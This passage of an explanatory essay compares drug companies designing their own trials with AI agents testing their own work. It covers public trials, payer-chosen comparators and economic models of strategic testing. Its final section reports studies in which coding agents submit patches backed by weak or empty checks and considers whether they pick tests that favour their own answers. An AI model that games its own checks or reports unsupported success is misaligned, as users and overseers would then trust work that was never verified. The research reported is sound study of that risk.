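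The endpoint was also poor at detecting harms that develop slowly. Tardive dyskinesia and diabetes can take years to develop, and a patient who feels well on a drug has little reason to stop taking it in the meantime. CATIE ran for 18 months, which is long for an antipsychotic trial but too short to compare these harms.

### Other public trials

Like CATIE, CUtLASS was a public trial that put older drugs back into the comparison. Britain's health service funded the trial, which assigned 227 patients to an older or a newer antipsychotic and let the psychiatrist choose the drug within each group. After a year, the patients on older drugs had slightly better quality of life, though the difference could have been chance. Letting doctors choose made the comparison realistic but harder to interpret, since about half the patients in the older group received the same drug, sulpiride.

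ALLHAT, a much larger American trial, did the same for high blood pressure. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute led it, and Pfizer, which made two of the drugs, contributed money. In 2002 the investigators reported results for 33,357 people aged 55 or over who had taken chlorthalidone, a cheap diuretic, or one of two newer drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril. They counted heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease rather than relying on blood pressure. After six years the rates were between 11.3 and 11.5 percent on all three drugs, but heart failure was more common on amlodipine than on the diuretic (10.2 percent versus 7.7).

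The investigators had already stopped a fourth drug, doxazosin, in 2000 because patients on it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on chlorthalidone. Doxazosin lowered blood pressure almost as well, so a trial that measured only blood pressure would probably have missed the problem.

ALLHAT's designers made debatable choices of their own. When one drug didn't control a patient's blood pressure, the protocol had doctors add others that worked poorly with lisinopril, and blood pressure stayed about 2 mmHg higher on lisinopril than on chlorthalidone. Critics thought this had put lisinopril at a disadvantage, much as unequal rules can disadvantage a drug in a company's trial.

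The largest recent example is SINO (Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants), a Chinese trial in 3,067 patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia. Yue and colleagues call it "industry-independent" in *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients*, and Freudenreich (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, also says it had no industry funding. The trial compared haloperidol, perphenazine and five newer drugs for six weeks, and the people rating symptoms did not know which drug a patient was taking.

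Olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptom scores by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than aripiprazole, quetiapine and ziprasidone, but did not significantly outperform haloperidol or perphenazine. Side effects differed much more. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports movement disorders in 9 percent of patients on olanzapine and 8 percent on quetiapine, compared with 26 to 55 percent on the other five drugs, of which haloperidol had the highest rate.

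To limit exposure to the older drugs, SINO's researchers gave each of them to about 250 patients, half as many as received each newer drug. Like CATIE, SINO therefore had less power to compare old drugs with new ones than to compare most of the new drugs with one another, even though the old-versus-new comparison was the one companies had neglected.

### When the payer names the comparator

A less expensive way to limit the sponsor's choices is to let the company run the trial but have an independent body choose the treatment its drug is compared with. Germany has done this since 2011. A company that launches a new drug there submits a dossier on what the drug adds to existing treatment. The Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what public insurance covers, names the "appropriate comparator therapy" for the dossier. The comparator must be suitable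 according to current medical knowledge and should normally be approved for the disease. The committee prefers treatments that have already shown a benefit patients would notice.

The company can ask the committee about the comparator before starting a trial, and it can still use a different one. But if the company doesn't provide evidence on the committee's comparison, the committee will usually find that an added benefit is unproven. The drug stays legal to sell, but insurers then have a strong argument for a low price.

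The diabetes drug linagliptin was an early case. The committee wanted a comparison with a sulfonylurea, a cheap drug of an older type. Boehringer Ingelheim and Eli Lilly instead submitted a comparison with sitagliptin, a newer drug of the same type as their own. The committee found no proven added benefit, and the companies kept linagliptin off the German market.

Such findings are common. Beate Wieseler and two colleagues at the institute that assesses dossiers for the committee counted 216 drugs that entered the German market between 2011 and 2017. They reported a considerable or major added benefit for 54 (25 percent) and no proven added benefit for 125 (58 percent). The 125 include drugs that faced the right comparator and failed to do better, so the 58 percent is not a count of mismatched comparators. But all 125 reached patients without good evidence that they improved on existing treatments.

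Companies object that they can't run a separate trial for every country. The European Union has tried to reduce that problem with joint clinical assessments, which began in January 2025 for new cancer drugs and for gene and cell therapies. The assessments will extend to drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and to all newly authorised drugs in 2030. Each country states which patients, comparators and outcomes it needs evidence on. The assessors combine these requests into one scope, and the company has to address all of it. Their report describes the evidence, but each country still decides whether the drug is worth paying for.

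The scope can include many more comparisons than any single trial covers. If countries ask about three groups of patients and four comparators for each, the company has to address 12 comparisons. An ordinary trial with one comparator arm covers at most three of them. The company has to fill the gaps by comparing results across separate trials, which is less reliable because the patients may differ.

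Timing is a more serious problem, because the assessors set the scope while the European Medicines Agency is reviewing the drug, and the pivotal trial has usually finished by then. Companies can request a joint consultation earlier, but places are limited. Most of the drugs that went through the process in its first two years were in trials designed before it began, so these cases can't show whether companies will now choose better comparators.

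### Who would pay for independent trials?

Under a 2003 law, drug companies pay the Italian Medicines Agency 5 percent of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors. Part of the money funds research that companies have little reason to do.

ShortHER, an independently funded trial, tested whether women with early breast cancer could take trastuzumab (Herceptin) for nine weeks instead of a year. A maker has no commercial reason to find out whether patients need less of its drug. Among about 1,250 women, 85 percent of those treated for nine weeks were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with 88 percent of those treated for a year. The trial failed to show that the shorter treatment was non-inferior, although the shorter treatment caused far fewer heart problems. A trial the maker doesn't control can still support the treatment the maker recommends.

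In 2004, Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed that drug companies pay a share of their revenue to a public institute for drug trials, which would hire academic researchers to design and run the trials. Companies would no longer test their own drugs before approval.

An essay in ProMarket gives a further reason for public funding. Its author found in Oostrom's data on antidepressants that the sponsor's advantage was larger for drugs with more common and distinctive side effects. Such side effects can reveal who is taking the drug, and the author suspects that doctors in sponsored trials then rate those patients too generously. This is only a correlation, and drugs with obvious side effects may differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, changing the design alone would not remove the bias, because some of it comes from the people who judge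 the patients.

### What independence costs

A single trial costs little compared with what a health system spends on drugs. CATIE cost about $44 million, while Americans spent $10 billion on the newer antipsychotics in 2004, according to California Healthline's *Older Schizophrenia Medication as Effective as Newer Treatments, Study Finds*. At that rate, the trial cost less than two days' spending on those drugs.

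Replacing every company trial with a public one would cost billions of dollars a year. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, and Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. At that price, one trial for each approved drug would cost between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The total would be higher, because a public institute would also have to test the drugs that fail.

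Public trials also tend to come late. SINO appears to be the trial described in *Longitudinal trajectory analysis of antipsychotic response in patients with schizophrenia* (2020), which recruited patients in 2010 and 2011. If so, the comparison of the seven drugs came out about 14 years after the last patient enrolled. By then, as Freudenreich points out, American psychiatrists wanted to know how these drugs compared with xanomeline-trospium, a new drug that works differently and wasn't in the trial.

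Trial results may do little to change what doctors prescribe once their habits have formed. In the years after CATIE, doctors still rarely prescribed perphenazine to New York Medicaid patients with schizophrenia, according to *The NIMH-CATIE Schizophrenia Study*. Drug makers had also prepared for the results, and RPM Report's *CATIE* describes how they turned a threatening trial into publicity for their brands' strengths.

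Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because an independent designer needs to know the drug. CATIE's researchers could draw on years of ordinary prescribing as well as the makers' advice, and they still could not rule out that the approved doses of quetiapine and ziprasidone were too low. When a drug is not yet on the market, the company has almost all the knowledge about dose. A public body could demand the data, but it would still have to rely on the company's early studies.

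Independent designers can have leanings too. Most of CATIE's authors had received research money or fees from makers of the newer drugs, which may have encouraged them to believe that those drugs would do better. Payers such as the insurers on Germany's committee have the opposite interest, because they save money when a new drug shows no added benefit. This gives them a reason to favour a demanding comparator, which would stop more useless drugs from passing, but also more useful ones.

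## What does economic theory predict when the party being judged picks the test?

Public trials cost too much to replace most company trials, so drug makers will keep designing most of the tests of their own drugs. Economists have studied how much a party can gain by designing the test of its own claim. In their models, a claimant wants a claim accepted whether or not it is true, and a judge who wants to accept only true claims decides after seeing the test result. In the examples below, the claimant is a drug company and the judge is a regulator.

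### A lenient test, honestly reported

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a company and a regulator agree a new drug has a 30 percent chance of working. The regulator approves any drug that is at least 50 percent likely to work after the trial. Without a trial, it rejects the drug. If the trial always gave the right answer, the regulator would approve 30 of every 100 such drugs.

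The company can win more approvals with a less accurate trial. It picks a design that every working drug passes and that a useless drug passes with probability 3/7 (about 43 percent). Of 100 such drugs, the 30 that work all pass, and so do 30 of the 70 useless ones. The regulator approves all 60, half of which do nothing. The company reports every result truthfully. The regulator knows the false-pass rate and knows that the company chose the design to win approvals, but still has no reason to refuse, because a drug that passes is exactly 50 percent likely to work.

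The figure of 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that the claim is true before the test, and t is the probability the judge requires, the highest false-pass rate at which the judge will still accept a pass is

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − t) ÷ t.

If the rate were any higher, a drug that passed would be less than 50 percent likely to work, and the regulator would ignore the result. The table shows the company's best choice for drugs with different initial chances of working, with the regulator's requirement fixed at 50 percent.

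| Chance the drug works, before the trial | False-pass rate the company picks | Drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% |

The more plausible a claim is initially, the weaker the test needed to get it accepted. If the regulator already thinks the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true, it would approve without any trial, so the company has no reason to offer one.

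The regulator gains nothing from the company's trial. If the regulator rejected all 100 drugs without a trial, it would judge 70 correctly. With the trial, it approves 60 drugs, 30 of them correctly, and correctly rejects the other 40, so it still judges 70 correctly.

The regulator does much better if it rejects any trial with a false-pass rate above 5 percent. The company then picks a rate of exactly 5 percent, and 33.5 drugs in 100 pass, about 90 percent of which work. The regulator is now right about 96.5 drugs in 100. Requiring a 90 percent probability that a drug works, instead of 50 percent, would have almost the same effect, but the regulator would have to commit to it beforehand. This is because a regulator that minds approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one equally will want to approve any drug that a trial has left slightly more than 50 percent likely to work.

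The conventional significance level, which regulators already use, resembles such a cap. But it limits only how often an ineffective drug passes by luck in a well-designed trial, as the inert blood pressure pill showed.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the company knows no more than the regulator about whether the drug works. If the company knew more, its choice of test would reveal some of what it knew. A company sure of its drug could pick a strict trial to set itself apart, and the regulator would grow suspicious of any company that picked a lenient one. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the regulator sees which test the company ran and the result. They call medical research an "especially clear example" of a setting that fits, because companies must register trials and submit designs to the FDA in advance. It fits less well than they suggest, since published papers often depart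 from the registered outcomes, as Goldacre's team found.

Within these assumptions, 60 percent is the maximum, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a claimant facing a rational judge can't gain more under any other way of communicating. That limit no longer holds if the judge is wrong about the test. Kamenica's 2019 review limits the theory to decision makers who understand how the information was generated. Suppose the regulator believes that a trial has a false-pass rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 76 percent. It will approve 83 drugs in 100 and expect about 90 percent of them to work, but only 36 percent will.

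### Many tests and one report

A cap on each test also fails if the company can run the test repeatedly and show only the best result. If a useless drug passes each independent test with probability 0.05, the chance that it passes at least one of n tests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40 percent for 10 tests and 64 percent for 20. Ten strict tests with nine results hidden are therefore about as lenient as the single test with a rate of 3/7. Of the 100 drugs above, about 58 would be able to show a pass, and only 52 percent of those would work.

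A regulator that knows about all ten tests can correct for them. If it lowers the false-pass rate of each test to 0.5 percent, the chance that a useless drug passes at least one falls back to about 4.9 percent. A judge who doesn't know the number of tests has to estimate how often researchers try again. Using evidence from the social and medical sciences, the economists McCloskey and Michaillat calculate that a judge who wants an actual false-pass rate of 5 percent should set the nominal rate at about 1 percent.

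In theory, a company can't hide its failures from a regulator that knows how many trials it ran. If it ran ten trials and reports six successes, the regulator can infer that the other four failed, since the company would have reported them if they had succeeded. A company with seven successes therefore has every reason to report the seventh. Economists call this unravelling. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly find that letting a company conceal the result of a single trial changes nothing, provided that the regulator knows which trial it ran and the company can't fake what it reports.

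A company's silence reveals much less when the regulator doesn't know whether it ran a trial. Suppose companies run a trial half the time, whether or not their drug works, and report only successes. Drugs that work always pass, and drugs that don't work pass 5 percent of the time. If the regulator hears nothing about a drug that had a 30 percent chance of working, that chance falls to 18 percent. If the regulator knew the company had run a trial, silence would mean the drug had failed, and the chance would fall to zero. This is why leaving antidepressant trials unpublished could mislead doctors but not the FDA, which had the full list of trials. Registration helps because outsiders then know how many results to expect.

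### When selection helps the judge

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a judge can sometimes learn at least as much from a hand-picked result as from a random one. It compares a judge who sees one random result with a judge who sees the best of several and knows how many there were. The second judge can raise the pass mark to allow for the selection. Whether the selection leaves the judge better or worse off depends on the noise, meaning the chance variation in results around the drug's true effect.

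Suppose a working drug scores on average two standard deviations higher than a useless one, and the judge always sets the pass mark so that 5 percent of useless drugs pass. The table shows how often a working drug passes under normal noise, which follows a bell curve, and under exponential noise, which produces extreme high results more often.

| Noise | One random result | Best of ten results |
|---|---|---|
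| Normal | 64% | 97% |
| Exponential | 37% | 32% |

With normal noise, the best of ten results varies about 40 percent less than a single result, so a real effect stands out more clearly. With exponential noise, it varies about 24 percent more, because the best result is often a fluke. Di Tillio and colleagues find one distribution in between, the Gumbel, for which selection makes no difference.

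Averages over many patients tend to follow the normal curve, so the favourable case is realistic. But the benefit is relative to seeing a single random result, and a judge who saw all ten would do better still. The benefit also disappears if the judge doesn't know about the other nine and mistakes the best of ten for an ordinary single result. The judge will then leave the pass mark unchanged, and 40 percent of useless drugs will pass.

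The effect on the judge also depends on how the claimant selects results. Di Tillio and colleagues also analyse truncation, in which the judge sees only results above a fixed level. With normally distributed noise, truncation harms the judge, even though picking the best of a known number of results helps. A journal that prints only significant results is truncating in roughly this way.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, applies the idea to randomised trials. In its model, a researcher with private information can manipulate a trial by enrolling the people who will benefit most from the treatment, by putting people with better expected outcomes in the treated group, or by reporting results selectively. In the paper's simple example, if wrongly accepting a treatment does enough harm, the judge loses from selective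 enrolment and selective reporting but gains from selective assignment. This is surprising because selective assignment breaks randomisation, the protection that reviewers care about most. The result depends on a judge who expects the manipulation and adjusts for it correctly, so it does not justify dropping randomisation.

Real evaluators may not adjust as well as the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports a laboratory test of this kind of model, with some participants acting as researchers and others as evaluators. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from the chance to manipulate the evidence, whereas the theory predicts that this chance sometimes hurts them because a wary evaluator is harder to convince.

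### How an expensive test keeps useless drugs away

The models so far ignore what a trial costs the company. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, argues that this cost is what makes a significance test useful to a regulator. A company that knows its drug is useless will run a trial only if the expected reward exceeds the cost:

false-pass rate × reward > cost, or false-pass rate > cost ÷ reward.

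If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company with an ineffective drug loses money on average by running the trial when the false-pass rate is below 0.05. The company therefore doesn't run it, and the regulator never has to tell its drug from an effective one.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same test can work well or badly depending on the reward for passing. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and useless drugs pass 5 percent of the time while working drugs pass 80 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. In that case, if there are 20 useless drugs for every working one, 56 percent of approved drugs will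 be useless.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) points out that anyone can think up almost unlimited bad ideas, so that ratio of 20 to one may be less pessimistic than it sounds. A regulator can't observe how many bad ideas its current rules keep away, so it can't assume that few would arrive if it relaxed those rules. Bates and colleagues mention the many drug candidates that companies have abandoned.

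They also estimated the expected profit from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the pivotal trials cost $50 million in total.

| Approval requires | False-pass rate | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
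| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues point to aducanumab, which the FDA approved after one successful trial and one failed trial.

This also bears on whether to require one pivotal trial or two. If each trial costs $25 million, requiring two successes deters a company with a useless drug unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. Requiring only one success at the conventional level lowers that threshold to $1 billion, because the company spends half as much and is 40 times as likely to pass. The FDA's demand for confirmatory evidence would raise the $1 billion threshold, by an amount that depends on how hard such evidence is to produce for a useless drug.

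Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, is less worried about current standards. He divides an average late-stage trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of about $802 million, and finds that a false-pass rate of up to 14.9 percent would deter companies with a typical useless drug. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the limit falls to 2.7 percent. Bates and colleagues get stricter limits because they assume cheaper trials and larger rewards. Their assumptions seem better here, since a company gambling on a useless drug would choose a small trial and a big market.

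Both papers assume the company knows whether its drug works, which is seldom true. Tetenov (2014) shows that the rule can fail when the company is unsure. In one of his examples, a drug has a 90 percent chance of being harmful and a 10 percent chance of doing an equal amount of good. The trial costs half a unit of money. If approved, a drug with no effect would earn one unit and a beneficial one would earn ten. A false-pass rate of 50 percent is just low enough to deter a company that knows its drug has no effect. But the unsure company expects a profit of 0.34 units from the trial because of the small chance of a large reward, while patients lose on average. Tetenov proves that the rule still works, under certain statistical assumptions, if the company's reward doesn't rise ever more steeply with the drug's quality. Blockbuster drugs may well violate that condition. *Strategic Hypothesis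 Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also models a company that is unsure about its drug, and derives the significance threshold a regulator should choose in response.

Regulators could deal with large rewards by tying the profit they permit to the evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that under the usual rule, only the size of the market limits what a company can earn from a useless drug. Bates and colleagues propose a cap equal to the trial's cost multiplied by an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. For instance, a trial with a 5 percent false-pass rate could score 20 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the trial cost $50 million, a pass would let the company earn up to $1 billion, but a company testing a useless drug would on average only recover the trial's cost. To earn $10 billion, the company would need a test with a false-pass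 rate of 0.5 percent. The proposal remains theoretical because the FDA has no power to cap profits.

### When tests cost almost nothing

A high cost also discourages repeated attempts. Tetenov notes that if one trial loses money on average for a company with a useless drug, so does a series of them, because the company pays for each one in advance. The danger of showing the best of many results therefore grows as tests become cheaper. On average, a useless drug needs 20 attempts to pass a test with a 5 percent false-pass rate. The table shows what happens to both protections if approval is still worth $1 billion.

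| Cost of one test | False-pass rate above which trying pays | Average spending until a 5% test is passed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% | $1 billion |
| $500,000 | 0.05% | $10 million |
| $50 | 0.000005% | $1,000 |

If a test is free, a party whose product or answer should fail can still expect to gain by taking it, as long as the false-pass rate is above zero, however small the reward. This matters for AI systems because a computer can check many of their answers in seconds.

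The regulator could replace the missing cost with a fee. In Tetenov's 2014 paper, if companies know exactly how good their drugs are and those with better drugs earn more from approval, the regulator doesn't need evidence. It can approve any company willing to spend as much as a useless drug would earn, because only companies with something better would find that worthwhile. No sensible regulator would go this far, since companies don't know their drugs that well, but the example shows how much the expense alone deters companies with useless drugs in this model.

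A penalty for failure could have the same effect. If the test is free, a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the reward for passing is $1 billion, then a penalty of about $53 million per failed attempt would make testing that drug lose money on average. The penalty would hardly discourage a company whose drug has an 80 percent chance of passing, because its expected penalty would be about $11 million against an expected reward of $800 million. But the company would save $53 million by hiding a failure, so the regulator would have to know about every attempt.

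### Reputation, liability and unknown faults

Tetenov's model covers a single encounter between a company and a regulator. In practice, companies return with other drugs, and one that has sold a useless drug may find regulators, doctors and insurers harder to convince. Bates and colleagues also leave out lawsuits and insurers' reluctance to pay well for a drug with weak evidence. All of these reduce what a company can expect to gain from a useless drug. If approval is worth $1 billion but the company has an even chance of later losing $1.2 billion in court, the expected net reward is $400 million, and a $50 million trial deters the company from testing a useless drug at any false-pass rate up to 12.5 percent.

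These penalties depend on somebody later finding out that the drug doesn't work. That can take many years, as it did with Makena. A small company with one product also has less future business to lose.

The most serious omission is that the judge may not know the false-pass rate of a test the claimant designed. Tetenov's rule still works as a deterrent when companies choose their own trial design, but only if the regulator knows the design's cost and statistical properties and sets the threshold to match. He leaves open whether the regulator should also discourage some designs altogether.

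Cheap tests make it easy to ask for more evidence, but if the tests are faulty, asking for more may not deter a company with a useless drug. Suppose a sound test costs $50 and useless drugs pass it 5 percent of the time. If the regulator requires six independent passes, a useless drug will succeed about once in 64 million tries, which is too rarely to justify spending $300 on the tests, even for a $1 billion prize. But if the test has a hidden fault that lets useless drugs through 76 percent of the time, they will pass all six about 19 percent of the time. The company would then spend $300 for an expected reward of about $190 million.

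## Do AI systems already choose tests that favour their own answers?

An AI system can often test its own answer at almost no expense, so people who rely on the result depend mainly on the test's design, which the system often chooses itself. Researchers have begun to study these choices in AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools. Coding agents repair software and test their repairs, and research agents propose an experiment, run it and write the paper.

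### The sponsor's four choices in AI form

A drug company can favour its product through its choice of comparator, comparator dose, patients and endpoint. An AI system can make a choice similar to each of these when it specifies the tests of its own answers.

| Drug company's choice | AI system's choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak comparator | Weak baseline (the method that a new one has to beat) | A sales forecast beats last year's average, although better forecasting methods exist |
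| Comparator at a poor dose | Rival method with poor settings | The system adjusts its own method 50 times and leaves the rival on its default settings |
| Patients likely to do well | Easy test cases | A delivery-date function faces only ordinary weekdays |
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy check in place of the required behaviour | A test confirms that a program produced a report, but not that the figures are right |

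The studies below mostly concern test cases and proxy checks. None measured whether AI systems pick weak baselines or leave rival methods badly tuned, so the AI versions of the haloperidol problem are possible but not established here.

### Three causes of an easy test

Suppose the delivery-date function from the first section wrongly treats public holidays as working days but still passes all ten of the system's own test cases.

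The system may have written weak tests because it overlooked holidays, in which case the same tests would have missed the same fault in anybody's function. It may instead have misunderstood the request when writing both the function and the tests. If it thought that couriers deliver on holidays, it may even have tested a holiday, but with the wrong expected date. Or it may have chosen tests that favoured its answer, by trying a holiday, seeing the function fail and leaving that case out.

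The programmer sees ten passes in each case, but researchers can tell the causes apart by changing whose code the system tests and what information it has. If the system writes weak tests, it should also write them for somebody else's code. If it misunderstood the task when writing both the code and the tests, its tests should be worse at catching its own mistakes than at catching other people's. If it chooses tests that favour its answer, it should stop doing so when researchers withhold information about which tests the answer is likely to pass.

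### How often is a patch that passes still wrong?

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. A coding agent receives a report and the project's code, and submits a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The graders then run tests that the agent has never seen.

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on these tasks and scored the patches at intermediate points as well as at the end. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the paper took 893 runs in which the agent ran tests on its patch and they passed, and compared the first passing test with the hidden ones.

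| What the agent had run | Share of runs | Patches that failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 28% |
| Other tests from the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 40% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 30% |

So even when the agent ran the right test file, 28 percent of its patches were wrong by the graders' standard. A likely reason is that the agent ran the file as it stood before the developers fixed the bug, since the graders add the new tests only when they score a patch. The existing tests could show that the patch had broken nothing they covered, but they might not have checked for the reported bug.

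The 28 percent depends partly on how many wrong patches the agent wrote, so it isn't a false-pass rate. It also doesn't measure how well agents design tests, because these agents were mostly running tests that the project's developers had written. Only about 45 of the 893 runs relied on the agent's own script alone.

The agent kept testing after its first passing test, which doesn't look like a search for an easy pass. In the simpler of the two programs that Yang and colleagues used to run it, the agent issued 18 more commands after that test, mostly for further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. When they asked it at that point, in 439 cases, whether it would submit its patch, it said yes in only 6 to 7 percent, and mostly ignored the question and carried on testing. Yet in 61 to 72 percent of the cases where it continued, its patch would already have passed the hidden tests. The standard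 instructions told the agent to test unusual cases, but replacing them with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by only 8 percent.

The extra testing seldom helped. Of every 100 runs in that program that passed a test, 25 to 34 had a wrong patch when they passed, and only 2 to 6 of the 100 later corrected it. The later tests usually missed the same errors as the first, much as a second drug trial with the same design repeats the first one's flaw. The results varied with the software around the model. In the other program, the same model ran more tests and changed its patch more often, and 7 to 9 of every 100 runs that passed a test later corrected a wrong patch.

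Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

### What an agent's checks can detect

A passing check is evidence that a bug is gone only if the check would have failed while the bug was there. Xu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* by rerunning the checks a coding agent had run on its patches, this time on the original faulty code and on the developers' own fix. The run on the faulty code works like a placebo arm. If a check passes there too, its pass on the agent's patch is no evidence that the repair worked.

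Xu and Wu give the example of a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. An agent changes the code and then checks that the output is a string of text. The check passes, but the output was already a string before the change, so as a test of whether the bug is gone, the check has a false-pass rate of 100 percent.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 110 tasks and collected 3,730 checks from 643 runs. Of these checks, 2,548 passed on the agent's patch and gave usable results on the other two versions.

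| On the faulty code | On the developers' fix | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

Of the checks, 46 percent passed on the faulty code. That is partly to be expected, because a good engineer also runs tests to make sure that a repair hasn't broken anything else, and those tests should pass both before and after the repair. It is more worrying that, when the agent worked without any prompting from the researchers, 23.8 percent of its runs ended with a submitted patch and no passing check that could have detected the bug. Even this figure may overstate the problem, since Xu and Wu counted only checks made after the agent's first change to the code, which leaves out any earlier check that reproduced the bug.

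The agent did run checks that its patches failed. About a fifth of the 3,730 checks gave no positive result on the agent's own code. An agent that ran only tests it was sure to pass would have produced few such results.

### Does pointing out an empty check help?

Xu and Wu also tried to improve the checks. They ran every task twice in each of three versions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, each time a check passed, the agent received a general reminder that such a check might cover only part of the reported problem. In the third, the message stated whether the check also passed on the original faulty code.

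| | No message | Reminder | Result on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending with no check that could detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one check that could | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Patches that passed the official tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

When Xu and Wu compared runs of the same task, the specific message reduced poorly supported submissions by 7.8 percentage points more than the reminder did (confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). They had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice, so this effect, though real, may be too small.

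The agent could therefore write better checks than it usually did. This is better explained by an oversight than by a preference for favourable tests, because an agent that preferred empty checks would have little reason to replace them after learning that they were empty. This is only weak evidence, however, because the message also asked the agent to consider whether its testing was sensitive to the reported problem.

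Better checks didn't lead to better repairs. The share of successful patches rose by only 0.5 percentage points more than with the reminder, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.7. Across the whole experiment, information about the checks helped predict which patches would succeed. But a simple bug may be both easier to fix and easier to test, which would produce that pattern even if the checks had no effect on the repairs. Xu and Wu also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that prompting six models to write more or fewer tests made no detectable difference to their success.

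The amount of empty checking also depends heavily on the model and how people run it. On the same 20 tasks, 40.5 percent of runs by a second model, GPT-5.6-terra, ended without a check that could detect the bug, compared with 18.9 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. For GPT-5.6-terra, the general reminder reduced the figure by 7.5 percentage points, and the specific message had no detectable further effect. When the researchers required GPT-5.6-sol to write a plan first and verify its work at the end, its figure was 8.3 percent. These smaller comparisons are uncertain, but a simple change in procedure may matter as much as detailed feedback.

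### Weak tests with no answer to protect

Two recent benchmarks suggest that agents also write poor tests for other people's work, so protecting their own work is probably not the only reason they write poor tests.

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 619 bug reports and asked them to write tests but not fixes. The researchers had collected 82,579 patches for these bugs from many AI models, and the projects' official tests accepted 27,749 of them. A good set of tests should fail on the faulty code, pass on the developers' fix, accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones.

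| | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| Incorrect patches rejected, on average | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| Correct patches accepted, on average | 50.2% | 66.8% |
| Everything right on the same task | 9.2% | 7.1% |

The 9.2 percent was the highest score any system achieved. The standard was severe, because each task had about 133 patches and a single mistake meant failure. The averages are more informative about the kind of errors. GPT-5.6-sol's tests let through at most 11 percent of the incorrect patches, but they also failed to accept half of the correct ones, so they were poor tests without being lenient. A drug company in the same position would be running trials that rejected half of all good drugs, including its competitors' and its own.

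A low false-pass rate can still leave many wrong answers among those that pass. About a third of the patches in the collection were correct. At GPT-5.6-sol's average rates, roughly 17 of every 100 patches would be correct and pass, and up to 8 would be wrong and pass. So almost a third of the passing patches could be wrong, close to the share Yang and colleagues found for a different model and different tests.

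In one of the benchmark's examples, a test was both too lenient and too strict. Caddy, a web server, failed to start when its settings listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests rejected. It also required an error message when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. The bug report had mentioned neither the order nor the empty list. Some patches that fail hidden tests may therefore have missed a requirement that nobody had stated.

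Lu and colleagues also found that test-writing improves with training. They took a small model already trained on examples of software repair and added examples of test-writing, selected by how well the tests had separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks on which the model got everything right rose from 1.3 to 3.9 percent, and its repair rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5 to 71.8 percent. These gains suggest that much of the problem is a lack of skill, though some of the improvement may come from the extra training data.

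The other benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), includes 90 tasks in which an agent writes tests for code that already works. The graders run the tests on the working code, then replace the relevant code with a version that does nothing and run the tests again. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

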